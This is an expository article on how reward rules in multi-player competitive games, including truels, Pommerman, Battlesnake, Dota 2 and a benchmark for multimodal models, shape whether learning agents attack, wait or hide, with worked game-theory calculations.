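Draws do not break the equivalence if the rules keep the players' total reward fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Agents in Colonel Blotto* (Noel, 2022) uses such a rule for a game in which players divide coins among several battlefields. Joint winners share a reward of 1 and the losers share a penalty of 1, so the total is zero as long as somebody loses. The organisers of the Pommerman competitions replayed drawn matches. If the replay was also a draw, their rules required further replays on a shrinking board until somebody won.

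Discounting can change the total too. Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss 0, with γ = 0.99. A win after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 at the start of the match. If the losing player holds out for another 100 steps, the win is worth only about 0.13, so the winner loses about 0.23 and the loser gains nothing. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the loser's gain still equals the winner's loss, because the delay reduces the loser's penalty by the same amount.

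Some rewards also include something of value other than rank. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) trains agents on a mixture of race time and a reward for winning. A manoeuvre that slowed both cars by a second might help an agent win, but it would lower the agent's reward for time, and the rival's lost second would not raise anyone's. Getting faster can therefore improve both parts of an agent's reward, while slowing a rival can improve only the reward for winning. Because an agent can get a high reward without placing high, the paper compares its agents by Elo rating, which is based on match results and gives more credit for beating stronger opponents.

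Harming a rival does not always change the order of finish. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied pay that depends on a worker's rank rather than on the amount produced. Under such a scheme, a one-point lead is worth as much as a fifty-point lead. Early in a match, taking points from a rival who is already behind may still help, because it makes a comeback less likely. Once the order is settled, it no longer helps an agent rewarded for rank, but an agent rewarded for relative score would still gain from every point its rival lost. The last-standing reward does not depend on the order below first place, so nobody gains by pushing a rival from second place to third.

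## With three or more players, whom does it pay to attack, and when does it pay to wait?

Under a last-standing reward, all the survivors benefit from a rival's death. A player therefore has to decide whom to shoot, and whether to shoot at all when somebody else might do it. Game theorists study both choices in the truel, a three-player duel. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, traces the problem to a puzzle that Kinnaird presented in 1946, and notes that in most versions the contestants shoot at each other's balloons.

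### The weakest player fires into the air

Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels* starts with an ordinary, non-quantum truel, or three-person duel, and uses the solution by game theorist Marc Kilgour. Kilgour also wrote a non-technical account with Steven Brams. Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob hits two times in three, and Charles never misses. They fire in that order, round after round, until one is left. The survivor gets 1 and the others get nothing. Anyone may fire into the air instead of at a rival.

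The solution starts with the duels that follow the first death. By the formula for alternating-fire duels, Alice beats Bob with probability 3/7 if she fires first and 1/7 if he does. Against Charles, she wins with probability 1/3 if she fires first, because she gets only one shot, and has no chance if he does.

Suppose all three are alive and it is Charles's turn. If he kills Bob, Alice fires next and misses two times in three, so he wins with probability 2/3. If he kills Alice, Bob fires next and misses only one time in three, so he wins with probability 1/3. Charles therefore shoots Bob. Firing into the air would give Bob another shot at him.

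Bob fires before Charles. If Bob kills Alice, Charles shoots next and kills him, so his only hope is to kill Charles. He then faces Alice in a duel where she fires first and he wins with probability 4/7.

That leaves Alice's opening shot. If she fires into the air, Bob kills Charles two times in three, and otherwise Charles kills Bob. Either way she fires first in the duel that follows:

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 0.40.

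If she shoots at Charles and hits, Bob fires first in their duel. If she misses, she is where firing into the air would have left her:

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 0.31.

If she shoots at Bob and hits, Charles kills her:

1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or about 0.26.

So Alice is better off missing, whichever rival she aims at. If she hits one, the other shoots next and has only her to shoot at. If she misses, Charles, the perfect shot, wins only if Bob and then Alice miss him, a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Bob's chance of winning is 8/21, or about 0.38.

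Alice needs both rivals dead. She waits at first only because one rival will kill the other, and she then gets the first shot at the survivor. From then on, she shoots every turn.

This depends on Bob being good enough to rely on. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, give a general condition for when the weakest player should pass. If the strongest never misses, the middle player hits with probability b and the weakest with probability c, their condition simplifies: the weakest should shoot at the strongest if

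b < (1 − b)²(1 − c),

and otherwise fire into the air. For b below about 0.32 the weakest should always shoot, and for b above about 0.38 it should always pass. In between, the answer depends on c. With b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, for example, hitting the strongest player gives the weakest a 32% chance of winning and missing gives it 28%, so the shot is worth taking. A limit on the number of rounds can also change the answer. Flitney and Abbott note that Alice may then do better at some stage by helping Bob against Charles.

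Some games don't allow passing. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias study a game in which players have to shoot at someone every turn. They prove that, for any number of players, it always has an equilibrium in which each player's choice of target depends only on who is alive and whose turn it is. If Alice had to shoot, she would aim at Charles and win 31% of the time, and Bob would become the favourite, with 54%.

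### Firing order can favour the strongest or the weakest

In Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, chance picks the next shooter from among the survivors before every shot. The equilibrium is then simple: everyone shoots at the strongest opponent, and nobody passes. If the three players hit with probabilities a > b > c, the formulas for their chances of winning are

- strongest: a² / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]
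- middle: b / (a + b + c)
- weakest: c(2a + c) / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]

The table applies four sets of rules to Alice, Bob and Charles. The last three rows are calculations from the rules, not published figures.

| Who fires when | Alice (1/3) wins | Bob (2/3) wins | Charles (1) wins | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, weakest first, passing allowed | 40% | 38% | 22% | 0% |
| Fixed order, weakest first, no passing | 31% | 54% | 15% | 0% |
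| Random shooter each time | 29% | 33% | 38% | 0% |
| All at once | 78% | 0% | 15% | 7% |

When the players shoot in random order, the strongest player becomes the favourite and Alice has no reason to pass. If she kills Charles, she is as likely as Bob to get the next shot, and her chance of winning rises to 1/3. If she misses, her chance stays at 29%.

When all three fire at once, Charles kills Bob in the first round while Alice and Bob both fire at Charles. Bob's choice of target is an assumption in the table, since he is certain to die and gains nothing from any target. Charles survives both shots with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so Alice is the sole survivor with probability 7/9. Firing into the air would lower her chance to 2/3. Ferguson points out that simultaneous fire can leave no winner, which happens here if Charles survives the first round and he and Alice then hit each other.

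The weakest player can also be the favourite under a random order. In Amengual and Toral's example, three players who hit 100%, 80% and 50% of the time win 29%, 35% and 36% of the time, the reverse of their skill ranking. If they all picked their targets at random, they would win 43%, 35% and 22% of the time. Choosing targets sensibly therefore lowers the best shot's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points and raises the worst shot's by the same amount, because both opponents aim at the best shot and nobody aims at the worst until someone has died.

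Being a better shot can still help. Amengual and Toral also worked out who would win a league in which players of every accuracy meet in every possible group of three. When the firing order is random, perfect shots win the most truels. When the weakest player fires first, the most successful players are those who hit a little over half the time. Strong players do worse in larger groups because everyone else aims at the best player. In simulations with four players, the most accurate tended to die first.

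All these results assume that the players know one another's accuracy. If a strong player's rivals couldn't tell how accurate it was, they would shoot at it less.

### When survivors can share the payoff

Under the rules so far, players receive no reward until only one of them is alive. Flitney and Abbott also consider players who value surviving alongside others. Surviving alone is worth 1, surviving as one of two is worth u₂, and surviving as one of three is worth u₃, where u₃ is above zero and no larger than u₂.

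Suppose three perfect shots fire in turn, with no limit on the number of rounds. If Alice kills Bob, Charles kills her, so shooting earns her nothing, while holding fire earns her u₃. The same is true for the other two, so all three hold fire and survive. In a duel between two perfect shots, whoever fires first wins because nobody is left to shoot back, but a third player can punish the first killer. This truce, like those in the duel, depends on the assumption that nobody knows which round will be the last.

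If a survivor gets the full payoff however many others survive, so that u₂ and u₃ are both 1, accuracy stops mattering. When everyone holds fire, each player already gets the maximum, so nobody needs to shoot. A player who never shoots gives the others no reason to fire in self-defence, which extends Knuth's remark about passing in a duel.

With the original accuracies, if the last two players always fight to the end, Charles has the most to gain from breaking the peace, because shooting Bob gives him a 2/3 chance of ending up alone. Peace therefore requires u₃, the value to each player of all three surviving, to be at least 2/3. If three survivors split a prize of 1, each gets only 1/3, so Charles shoots. If all three players are perfect shots, any u₃ above zero keeps the peace.

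### Leaving the attack to someone else

When Alice fires into the air, she is free riding, because she needs Charles dead but leaves Bob to shoot him. If she shot at Charles instead, his chance of winning would fall from 22% to 15%, but hers would fall too, from 40% to 31%. Bob's would rise from 38% to 54%, even though he took no part in the attack.

In that truel, Bob has to attack. Free riding becomes a problem for the attackers when each can wait for the other to attack. Suppose a strong player has a 50% chance of winning and two weaker players have 25% each. An attack on the leader always succeeds, but a lone attacker has a 20% chance of dying. If both attack, assume that at most one dies and that each is equally likely to be the one. Once the leader is dead, the surviving players have equal chances of winning. The table gives a weaker player's chance of winning.

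| | The other weaker player attacks | The other weaker player waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 50% | 40% |
| Wait | 60% | 25% |

Each of the two players behind the leader would prefer that the other attack, but would rather attack alone than leave the leader in place. If they can't coordinate and both play the same strategy, in equilibrium each attacks with probability 0.6. Neither attacks in 16% of cases, and the leader escapes. Overall, each has a 46% chance of winning, compared with 50% if they could rely on each other.

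This is an example of what Hughes and colleagues call an alliance dilemma. Two players face a third whose strategy is fixed, and both prefer acting together to acting alone or to neither acting. Greed or fear can stop them from cooperating. There is greed when a player gains by letting its partner act alone, and fear when acting alone is worse than neither acting. The example has greed (60% beats 50%) but no fear (40% beats 25%).

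Agents that learn independently do badly at such dilemmas. In Odd One Out, the game described earlier, a player wins by choosing differently from both others. If one opponent always makes the same choice, the other two agents could each average 3/8 of the prize by matching that choice three quarters of the time. Instead, they tended to learn never to match it, which leaves both with nothing.

Hughes and colleagues then tried a longer game. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must give one of its chips to someone else or throw it away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins, and players who tie for first share the prize, so each gets a third if all three throw their chips away. Two players who swap chips get half each, but whoever gives first risks getting nothing back. Three independent learners stopped giving. When the researchers replaced one of them with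 a program that copied another player's behaviour, that player learned to give, and the pair shut out the third.

The researchers also let agents offer one another contracts, which the game enforced if two offers matched. Two agents that could sign contracts reliably beat a third that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners. A looser version, which only fined agents for breaking a contract, also produced alliances, but only after the researchers forced agents to sign some contracts during training. Otherwise the agents would have learned that signing leads to fines before they learned to keep a contract.

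None of these games involves killing, and their winners can share the prize. When only the last player standing is rewarded, alliances are more fragile, because two players who eliminate the leader must then fight a duel that only one can win. Each also has reason to save its strength for that duel while its partner takes the risks of fighting the leader.

### Agents that learned not to attack

In a truel, everyone can shoot from the start, but agents in Pommerman, the four-player bomb game, first have to learn how to attack without killing themselves. Each begins in a corner of an 11-by-11 board, and wooden walls block the way to the others. An agent has to blast a path with bombs, which explode ten steps after it lays them and kill anyone in the flames, including the agent itself.

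Resnick and colleagues warned that an agent may learn never to lay bombs so that it doesn't blow itself up. They observed that laying bombs is strongly correlated with losing, although an agent has to use them well to win.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how likely a beginner is to die if it lays a bomb and then moves at random until the bomb explodes. On a typical starting board the probability is between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the agent's corner, and on an empty board it is 0.16. In the worst case, a narrow corridor, the agent survives with only one of the 5⁹ (almost two million) possible sequences of moves.

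If each bomb kills its owner with probability x, the chance of dying by the end of k bombs is

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ.

The paper uses the example of an agent that needs eight bombs to reach its enemies, which it describes as not uncommon. With x = 0.4, the probability that the agent fails to reach them is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 0.98. The few agents that do reach their enemies earn nothing for doing so, since the reward for winning comes only when all opponents are dead.

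For such an agent, hiding makes sense. In this training setup, a win counted 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose that hiding always brings a draw, and that an agent that survives its eight bombs always wins. Bombing is then better than hiding only if the agent has more than a 50% chance of surviving all eight, so the risk x per bomb must be below about 8%. A beginner's risk is five times that. But an agent that hides never gains the skill that would make bombing the better choice.

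Gao and colleagues tested this with three opponents that never moved or laid bombs. The agent could not win by waiting, because these opponents would never blow themselves up. It received shaping rewards, including 0.5 for each opponent it killed, but won none of the roughly 400,000 games it played in five days of training. The researchers then added a program that blocked any move certain to kill the agent. With the same rewards, the agent learned to hunt down all three opponents. It later won about 42% of its games against three copies of SimpleAgent, the game's standard scripted player. A player only as strong as SimpleAgent would win about a quarter.

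In a smaller experiment, Singh, Dhull and colleagues (2019, *Automated Gaming Pommerman*) trained an agent against three SimpleAgents. They report that it learned to fear bombs, looked for a corner between two walls, and waited for the others to eliminate themselves. It lost all five episodes they list. This is very little evidence about whether hiding works, because a player exactly as good as SimpleAgent, with a win rate of about 20%, would win none of five games about a third of the time. The description of the agent's behavior is more useful than the score, but it also rests on a handful of games.

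### What made Pommerman agents attack

Waiting sometimes won games by exploiting a particular opponent's weakness. In *Skynet*, Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) found it easy to train an agent that beat SimpleAgent without laying any bombs. The agent stood diagonally next to SimpleAgent and blocked its escape, leaving it stuck on its own bomb. This trick didn't work against other kinds of opponent.

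Their own agent, Skynet, played in teams of two. Its training changed three things:

- A filter removed moves into flames or into squares with no escape, and blocked bombs that were likely to hit a teammate.
- The agent received 0.5 for every enemy death, whoever caused it, and lost 0.5 when its teammate died. Smaller rewards encouraged it to explore and pick up items.
- It trained first against opponents that stood still, and then against opponents that moved randomly but safely and never laid bombs.

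The choice of opponents mattered because an agent rewarded for any enemy death can earn that reward by hiding while its enemies blow themselves up. Opponents without bombs can't blow themselves up, so the agent's team had to kill them, which made the task hard. Skynet won about 70% of games against the stationary team but never reached 20% against the moving one, and almost all the other games were draws. It still finished second among the learning agents in the 2018 competition.

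The same paper gives some evidence that waiting to attack can be good play. The researchers modified SimpleAgent to lay a bomb only when the bomb was certain to kill an opponent, and they report that this made a weak player strong. Skynet beat a team of the original SimpleAgents about 70% of the time, but won only around 10% of its games against the cautious version. Many of the rest were draws, so caution protected the modified agents more than it helped them win.

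Navocado, the top learning agent in that competition, overcame the tendency to avoid bombs in a different way. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) attributed the problem partly to the list of actions an agent could choose from. Navocado instead chose a destination anywhere on the board, and a standard path-finding program worked out the steps. Laying a bomb remained a separate action.

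They also raised the discount factor gradually, starting from 0.5. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its size, so an agent learns to dodge flames but has little reason to plan an attack. Navocado first learned to hide from explosions and collect items that were already in view. After the researchers added a reward for collecting items, it learned to blow up walls to find more. Later they let it kick bombs at opponents, and it began to attack more. The average game shortened from about 500 steps to 400. Since several settings changed, we can't tell from these results how much each one contributed.

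### Good waiting and failed exploration

Alice and the Pommerman agent that never lays a bomb both avoid attacking, but for different reasons. Alice has compared her options, and a hit would leave her worse off than a miss, even if she were a slightly better shot. The Pommerman agent has only ever used bombs badly, so it avoids them and has never learned what reward a competent attack would earn.

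One way to tell deliberate waiting from a lack of skill is to make attacking safer or easier to learn while leaving the rewards for winning unchanged. If the agent then attacks and wins more often, it had been waiting because it lacked skill. Gao and colleagues did this in their test with stationary opponents, where the only difference between the agents that learned and those that didn't was the block on suicidal moves. Another way is to change the opponents. An agent that waits for its rivals to destroy each other should stop waiting when they no longer do so, just as Alice starts shooting when one rival is left. An agent that hides from an opponent that will never move has not learned to attack.

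Results alone can mislead, because a strategy that does well against clumsy opponents may do badly against careful ones. For example, SimpleAgent tended to blow itself up, so agents earned rewards by waiting, whether or not they had a better plan.

### Rewards and rules that discourage hiding

In Battlesnake, several snakes compete on a grid to be the last one alive. A snake dies if it hits a wall or a body, or if it runs out of health, which it restores by eating. When two snakes collide head to head, the shorter one dies, and if they are the same length, both die. Eating makes a snake longer, so a snake can prepare for a safer attack by waiting and feeding first.

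Chung, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Battlesnake Challenge*, give the last surviving snake a reward of 1 and every snake that dies a reward of −1. Snakes also receive 0.002 for each turn they survive, which adds up to 0.6 over 300 turns. They suggest rewarding kills late in training, once the snakes can steer and feed themselves, but warn that this could make the snakes too aggressive.

Chung and colleagues found that games grew longer as the snakes learned, but this may reflect better steering, more caution towards rivals, or both. At first, the snakes died most often by trying to turn straight back into their own bodies. They made this mistake about ten times per measurement at the start of training and about three times after a million steps.

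*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces a combat simulator of the same name, in which two teams fight each other. Agents share a reward that rises when their enemies lose health and falls when they lose health. At the end, the team gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The paper reports that the penalty for losing often made agents overly cautious, so that they avoided combat, but it gives no figures. Because there were only two teams, the agents were not waiting for a third party to do the fighting.

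A simple calculation shows how a penalty can have this effect. Leave the health reward aside and suppose that a team wins a fight with probability w. If a draw by avoidance is worth 0, fighting is worth

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1,

so a team that expects to lose more often than it wins should stay away. If a loss cost nothing, fighting would be worth w, and even a weak team would have reason to try.

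TABX's rules don't allow draws. When time runs out, the team with the higher average share of its health left wins. If the averages are equal, the learning agents' team loses. Lee and colleagues made the rule one-sided to discourage teams from merely surviving. A team that never fights gets −1, and fighting can't give it a lower reward, though discounting still leaves a small reason to delay a loss.

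Changing the rules for draws doesn't help agents that have never managed to land a blow. In two of TABX's scenarios, an agent that comes within range of a stationary enemy loses health, and therefore reward, until it scores a hit. Hitting takes precise aim, so the first attempts to attack bring only losses. Lee and colleagues gave agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, whether or not they attacked. In one scenario, the agents began to win a meaningful share of their fights after about 15 million steps, and then moved towards the best way of fighting. In the other, the bonus sped up early progress, but results varied widely between runs, and agents that acted more randomly during training reached similar win rates after about 20 million steps.

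## What happens when kills, survival and rank are combined in one reward?

A reward for winning arrives once per match, and an unskilled agent may never receive it. Designers therefore often add a reward for each kill, as they did for several Doom and Pommerman agents. A kill comes sooner than a win, is easier to trace to the actions that produced it, and usually helps the agent win. But the kill reward also applies to kills that don't help, and it can lead an agent to take risks that lower its chance of winning.

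### How much a kill bonus changes the best play

In the four-player match from earlier, the last survivor gets a reward of 1. The players are equally good, and an attack always kills its target but also kills the attacker with probability c. Without a bonus, attacking raises a player's expected reward if c is below 1/4.

Now add a bonus b for each kill, which the attacker keeps even if it dies. Suppose that every death is somebody's kill and that the survivors share the later kills equally on average. An agent that holds back can then expect a quarter of a win and three quarters of a kill. If it attacks and survives, it has the bonus, a one-in-three chance of winning and two thirds of a kill still to come. Attacking pays if

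b + (1 − c)(1 + 2b)/3 > (1 + 3b)/4,

which simplifies to

c < (1 + 11b)/(4 + 8b).

With a bonus of b = 0.1, the agent should accept a risk of up to 44% instead of 25%. The effect is stronger in large matches because each player's chance of winning is smaller. In a hundred-player match, a bonus worth one hundredth of a win raises the acceptable risk from 1% to about 50%.

A kill bonus can make an agent take more risks even when no number of kills can add up to a win. Suppose b is 0.3. An agent that kills all three opponents and dies with the last one gets 0.9, which is less than any winner gets. The acceptable risk still rises to 67%, because the 0.3 for a kill is certain and the 1 for winning is not. An agent that expects no further kills has even less to lose by dying, so it should trade its life for a kill as soon as b exceeds its chance of winning.

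In some games the kill bonus doesn't change which strategy is best. If two players take turns shooting until one kills the other, the winner always has exactly one kill, so the bonus only raises the reward for winning from 1 to 1 + b.

### Rewards that cancel out

There is a way to reward progress during a match without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, called for a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state of the game. At each step, the agent receives the extra reward

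F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it, and γ the agent's discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential generally brings a reward, and moving back costs the agent that reward.

Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an episode of N steps:

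shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can affect where the episode ends but not the potential of the starting state, s₀, so Grześ requires the potential to be zero in every final state. The returns with and without shaping then differ only by a constant, so the same policy maximises both.

The requirement is easy to overlook. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state that gives a reward of 100 or in one that gives no reward. If the first state has a potential of 10 and the second has a potential of 1,000, the agent prefers the second for any γ above about 0.1.

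Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change is safe in every environment. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, Klassen (2016) describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle that rode in circles because it was rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalized for moving away. A kill bonus creates a similar loop when victims respawn, because the agent can keep killing the same opponent. A potential that depends on the number of living opponents prevents this by taking the reward back when the victim returns.

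The table shows four ways to give a reward of 0.1 for progress in a four-player match without respawning or discounting. An agent's episode ends when it dies or wins.

| Extra reward | Agent kills an opponent | Someone else kills an opponent | End of the episode | Total effect on the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of 0.1 per dead opponent | +0.1 | +0.1 | Agent pays everything back | None |
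| Potential of 0.1 per kill by the agent | +0.1 | 0 | Agent pays everything back | None |
| Ordinary kill bonus | +0.1 | 0 | Agent keeps everything | 0.1 per kill |
| Ordinary bonus for any opponent's death | +0.1 | +0.1 | Agent keeps everything | 0.1 per opponent outlived |

Under the first potential, the winner gains 0.1 for each of the first two deaths. The third death ends the match and reduces the winner's potential from 0.2 to zero, so the winner loses 0.2 on the same step that it receives 1 for winning. An agent that dies after one opponent's death loses the 0.1 it gained. With discounting, part of the loss comes earlier. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a potential of 0.1 loses 0.001 per step and the rest at the end.

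Under either potential, killing remains instrumental because the extra rewards sum to zero whether or not the opponent dies, whereas the ordinary kill bonus makes killing a terminal goal. The last row is really a rank reward, since an agent that outlives three opponents gets 0.3, one that outlives two gets 0.2, and so on.

Although the potentials cancel out, they change what the agent expects while it is still learning. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends an earlier proof that, for a common family of learning methods, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to starting the agent's estimate of each state's value at the potential. Experience can then correct these estimates. If the potential counts the agent's own kills, an untrained agent favours states it reaches by killing. If it counts dead opponents,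 the agent also favours states it reaches by hiding while others fight.

### When several agents learn together

Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria of a game with several agents. The shaping changes each agent's return by a constant, so each agent's best responses to the others stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that this holds even if every agent has a different potential. It also shows that any other form of extra reward changes the equilibria in at least some games.

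A game can have several equilibria, and reward shaping can affect which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent can choose a safe outcome worth 9. Otherwise each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't.

Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72% of runs. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. One that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero, but the agents then settled on the safe outcome, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. They mismatched consistently only when given an ordinary bonus of 10 for entering the matching stage and another 30 for a mismatch. Including the game's own payoffs, a mismatch was then worth 30 and a match 20.

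In the survival duel, an ordinary kill bonus stops unconditional peace from being an equilibrium, but a potential-based bonus does not. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 3 for having killed the rival, the killer gets 2.7 immediately and loses 0.3 on every later turn, for a discounted total of zero. The early 2.7 could still lead two learning agents to settle on shooting.

*ARMS* (2026) also shows that, in a game without chance events, changing the rewards doesn't change the equilibria if each agent's new reward ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the old one. A kill bonus added to a last-standing reward fails this condition because losses with kills then earn more than losses without them. When outcomes are uncertain, preserving the order isn't enough, because the sizes of the rewards determine which risks are worthwhile.

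### A penalty for killing in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, the system described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learned from a combined reward on a much larger scale. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Killed heroes respawn, but kills still matter because they bring gold and experience, which make heroes stronger, and because a dead hero can't defend its base.

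| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | +0.002 | The hero that gained it |

OpenAI added the penalty for killing because the gold and experience from a kill already brought a very high reward, not to make the agents peaceful. Suppose a kill brings 200 units of each. The gold is worth 1.2 and the experience 0.4, so after the 0.6 penalty the killer still gets 1. OpenAI also subtracted 0.16 from the reward for finishing off the game's minor computer-controlled units, which brought the total down to about 0.4.

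Lowering the rewards for gold and experience everywhere would also have reduced the reward for collecting them without killing anyone. A penalty on kills corrects the excess reward only where it occurs. The same method could correct any reward function that rewards a means to an end several times over. Because a kill can also earn other rewards, the sign of the kill term alone doesn't determine whether killing is rewarded overall.

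OpenAI modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but notes that the theoretical guarantees do not apply. Heroes keep the reward for gold even after they spend or lose the gold. The health reward is closer to a potential, because a hero that loses health and later recovers it loses reward and then regains the same amount, apart from discounting and other adjustments. Health counts for more when little is left. Losing the first half of full health reduces the reward by about 0.56, while losing the second half reduces it by about 1.44.

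#### Making the total zero

OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. When a hero dies and loses 1, each enemy therefore gains 0.2, for a team total of 1, whether an enemy hero or a building killed it. In the example with 200 gold and 200 experience, the killer's team gains 2 in total and the victim's team loses 2, ignoring health. Each hero gets 5 for winning the game and −5 for losing it.

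If the two teams' rewards sum to zero, they can't both profit from trading kills. But a team can still gain reward from a kill that brings it no closer to winning, as long as the other team loses the same amount.

Two further adjustments changed what a kill was worth. The first, team spirit, set how much of their rewards the heroes shared. At zero each hero kept its own rewards, and at one the five split everything equally, so a hero gained as much from a teammate's kill as from its own. OpenAI wanted agents that played for the team, but started with less sharing so that each hero could more easily learn which of its own actions had worked.

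The other adjustment cut all rewards by 40% every ten minutes, except the reward for winning or losing. Heroes are stronger late in a game and collect far more rewards then, so training would have concentrated on the late stages without this correction. After 45 minutes, the rewards for a kill were about a tenth of their original size, so the result of the game mattered relatively more.

#### How much the extra rewards mattered

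OpenAI Five was rewarded for things other than winning, but it still beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The researchers chose the reward weights at the start from their knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. They did not test the kill penalty separately, so its effect on how often the heroes fought is unknown.

In a small experiment, agents trained only on wins and losses learned much more slowly but eventually beat a scripted opponent consistently. They seemed weaker early in the game but had learned to coordinate their fights towards the end, so rewards for kills, gold and health were not necessary for learning to fight.

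The agents in this comparison also discounted future rewards differently. Those with shaping rewards had a horizon of about 180 seconds, while those without had a horizon of about an hour. With a 180-second horizon, a win 45 minutes away is discounted to less than a millionth of its value, so early in the game an agent has to rely almost entirely on the shaping rewards. An agent that learns only from the result needs the longer horizon.

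In *Gym-μRTS*, a smaller strategy game with a reward of the same type, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) gave their agent 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 1 for every valid attack it started, along with rewards for gathering resources and producing units. They point out that an agent can earn more from these activities than from winning. If their other rewards were equal, an agent that drew after 25 attacks would get 25, while one that won after 9 would get 19. They didn't raise the reward for winning to fix this, because very large rewards can make training less effective.

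The agent nevertheless learned to beat every competition bot that Huang and colleagues tried it against on the training map. One safeguard was a separate score, based only on wins, draws and losses, which they used to choose which of their trained agents to evaluate.

### ROAR: one kill for a whole match of survival

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, combined kills and survival in a test for multimodal models, which process images as well as text. In its competitive level, four models each control a character in a shooting game. A toxic zone closes in from the edge and covers the whole arena within five minutes, and the match ends early if only one character remains. A model's score is

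0.75 × (opponents killed)/3 + 0.25 × (time survived)/(length of the match).

One kill is therefore worth 0.25, the same as surviving the whole match. The goal stated in the prompt is to be the last survivor, but the formula includes no reward for that. A model that hides and outlives everyone gets 0.25, while one that kills two opponents and dies halfway through the match gets 0.625.

A model maximising this score should become less careful as the match goes on. At the start, a model that expects no other kills would break even by trading its life for a kill. Halfway through a match of fixed length, surviving the rest is worth only 0.125, so the same trade gains a net 0.125.

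The models played turn-based games, which waited for every model to answer, and real-time games, which advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds even while models were still working. The table shows their average scores in the competitive level and their shooting accuracy across all of ROAR's levels.

| Model | Turn-based score | Score at 250 ms | Score at 40 ms | Turn-based shooting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
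| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0% |

Survival can contribute at most 0.25, so anything above that has to come from kills. Gemini must have killed at least 2.3 opponents per turn-based match on average, and GPT-5.4 at least 1.2. Claude Haiku's shots almost never hit anything. If it killed nobody, its score of 0.18 means it survived 72% of the average match.

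The three weakest models scored slightly higher in real time, although they had less time to react. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models lost some of their advantage because they were also too slow. Gemini typically took more than three seconds to answer, and by then its target could have moved away, so Gemini was less dangerous to the others.

A separate test ran models on local hardware and recorded kills and survival times directly, combining results from the competitive level and a two-against-two level. At 250 milliseconds, Qwen 3.5 27B averaged 0.76 kills and survived for 250 seconds. A simple rule-based bot averaged 0.25 kills and 220 seconds, and Gemma 4 E4B killed no one and survived for 121 seconds. The players with more kills also survived longer, perhaps because killing removed threats, or because the same skills help with both.

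Wang and colleagues then added delays to Qwen 3.5 27B while it played against rule-based bots. A one-second delay cut its kills from 0.63 to 0.08 per match, but its survival time only from 242 to 195 seconds. With a three-second delay, it made no kills and survived for 136 seconds. Kills require a shot at the right moment, so delay reduces them much more than it reduces survival time. A score that gives kills three quarters of the weight therefore penalises slow models heavily.

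These results don't show how the scoring formula affects behaviour, because the models did not learn from it in these matches. The prompt told them that all visible characters were opponents and to "engage them without hesitation". It also said that firing in the game would harm nobody in the real world. Models may therefore have attacked because they were instructed to, and those that scored no kills may still have tried to get some.

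### What a kill is worth in places

Battle-royale competitions, in which many teams fight until one remains, often add points for kills to points for placement. The value of a kill then depends on where a team expects to finish. In the second Neural MMO contest, for example, placement points ranged from 10 for first place to none below eighth, and each kill earned half a point. The table also shows what would happen if each kill earned a full point.

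| Improvement in placement | Extra points | Equivalent kills at half a point each | Equivalent kills at one point each |
|---|---|---|---|
| From second to first | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| One place up, between seventh and second | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| From eighth to seventh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From ninth to eighth | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One place up, between sixteenth and ninth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

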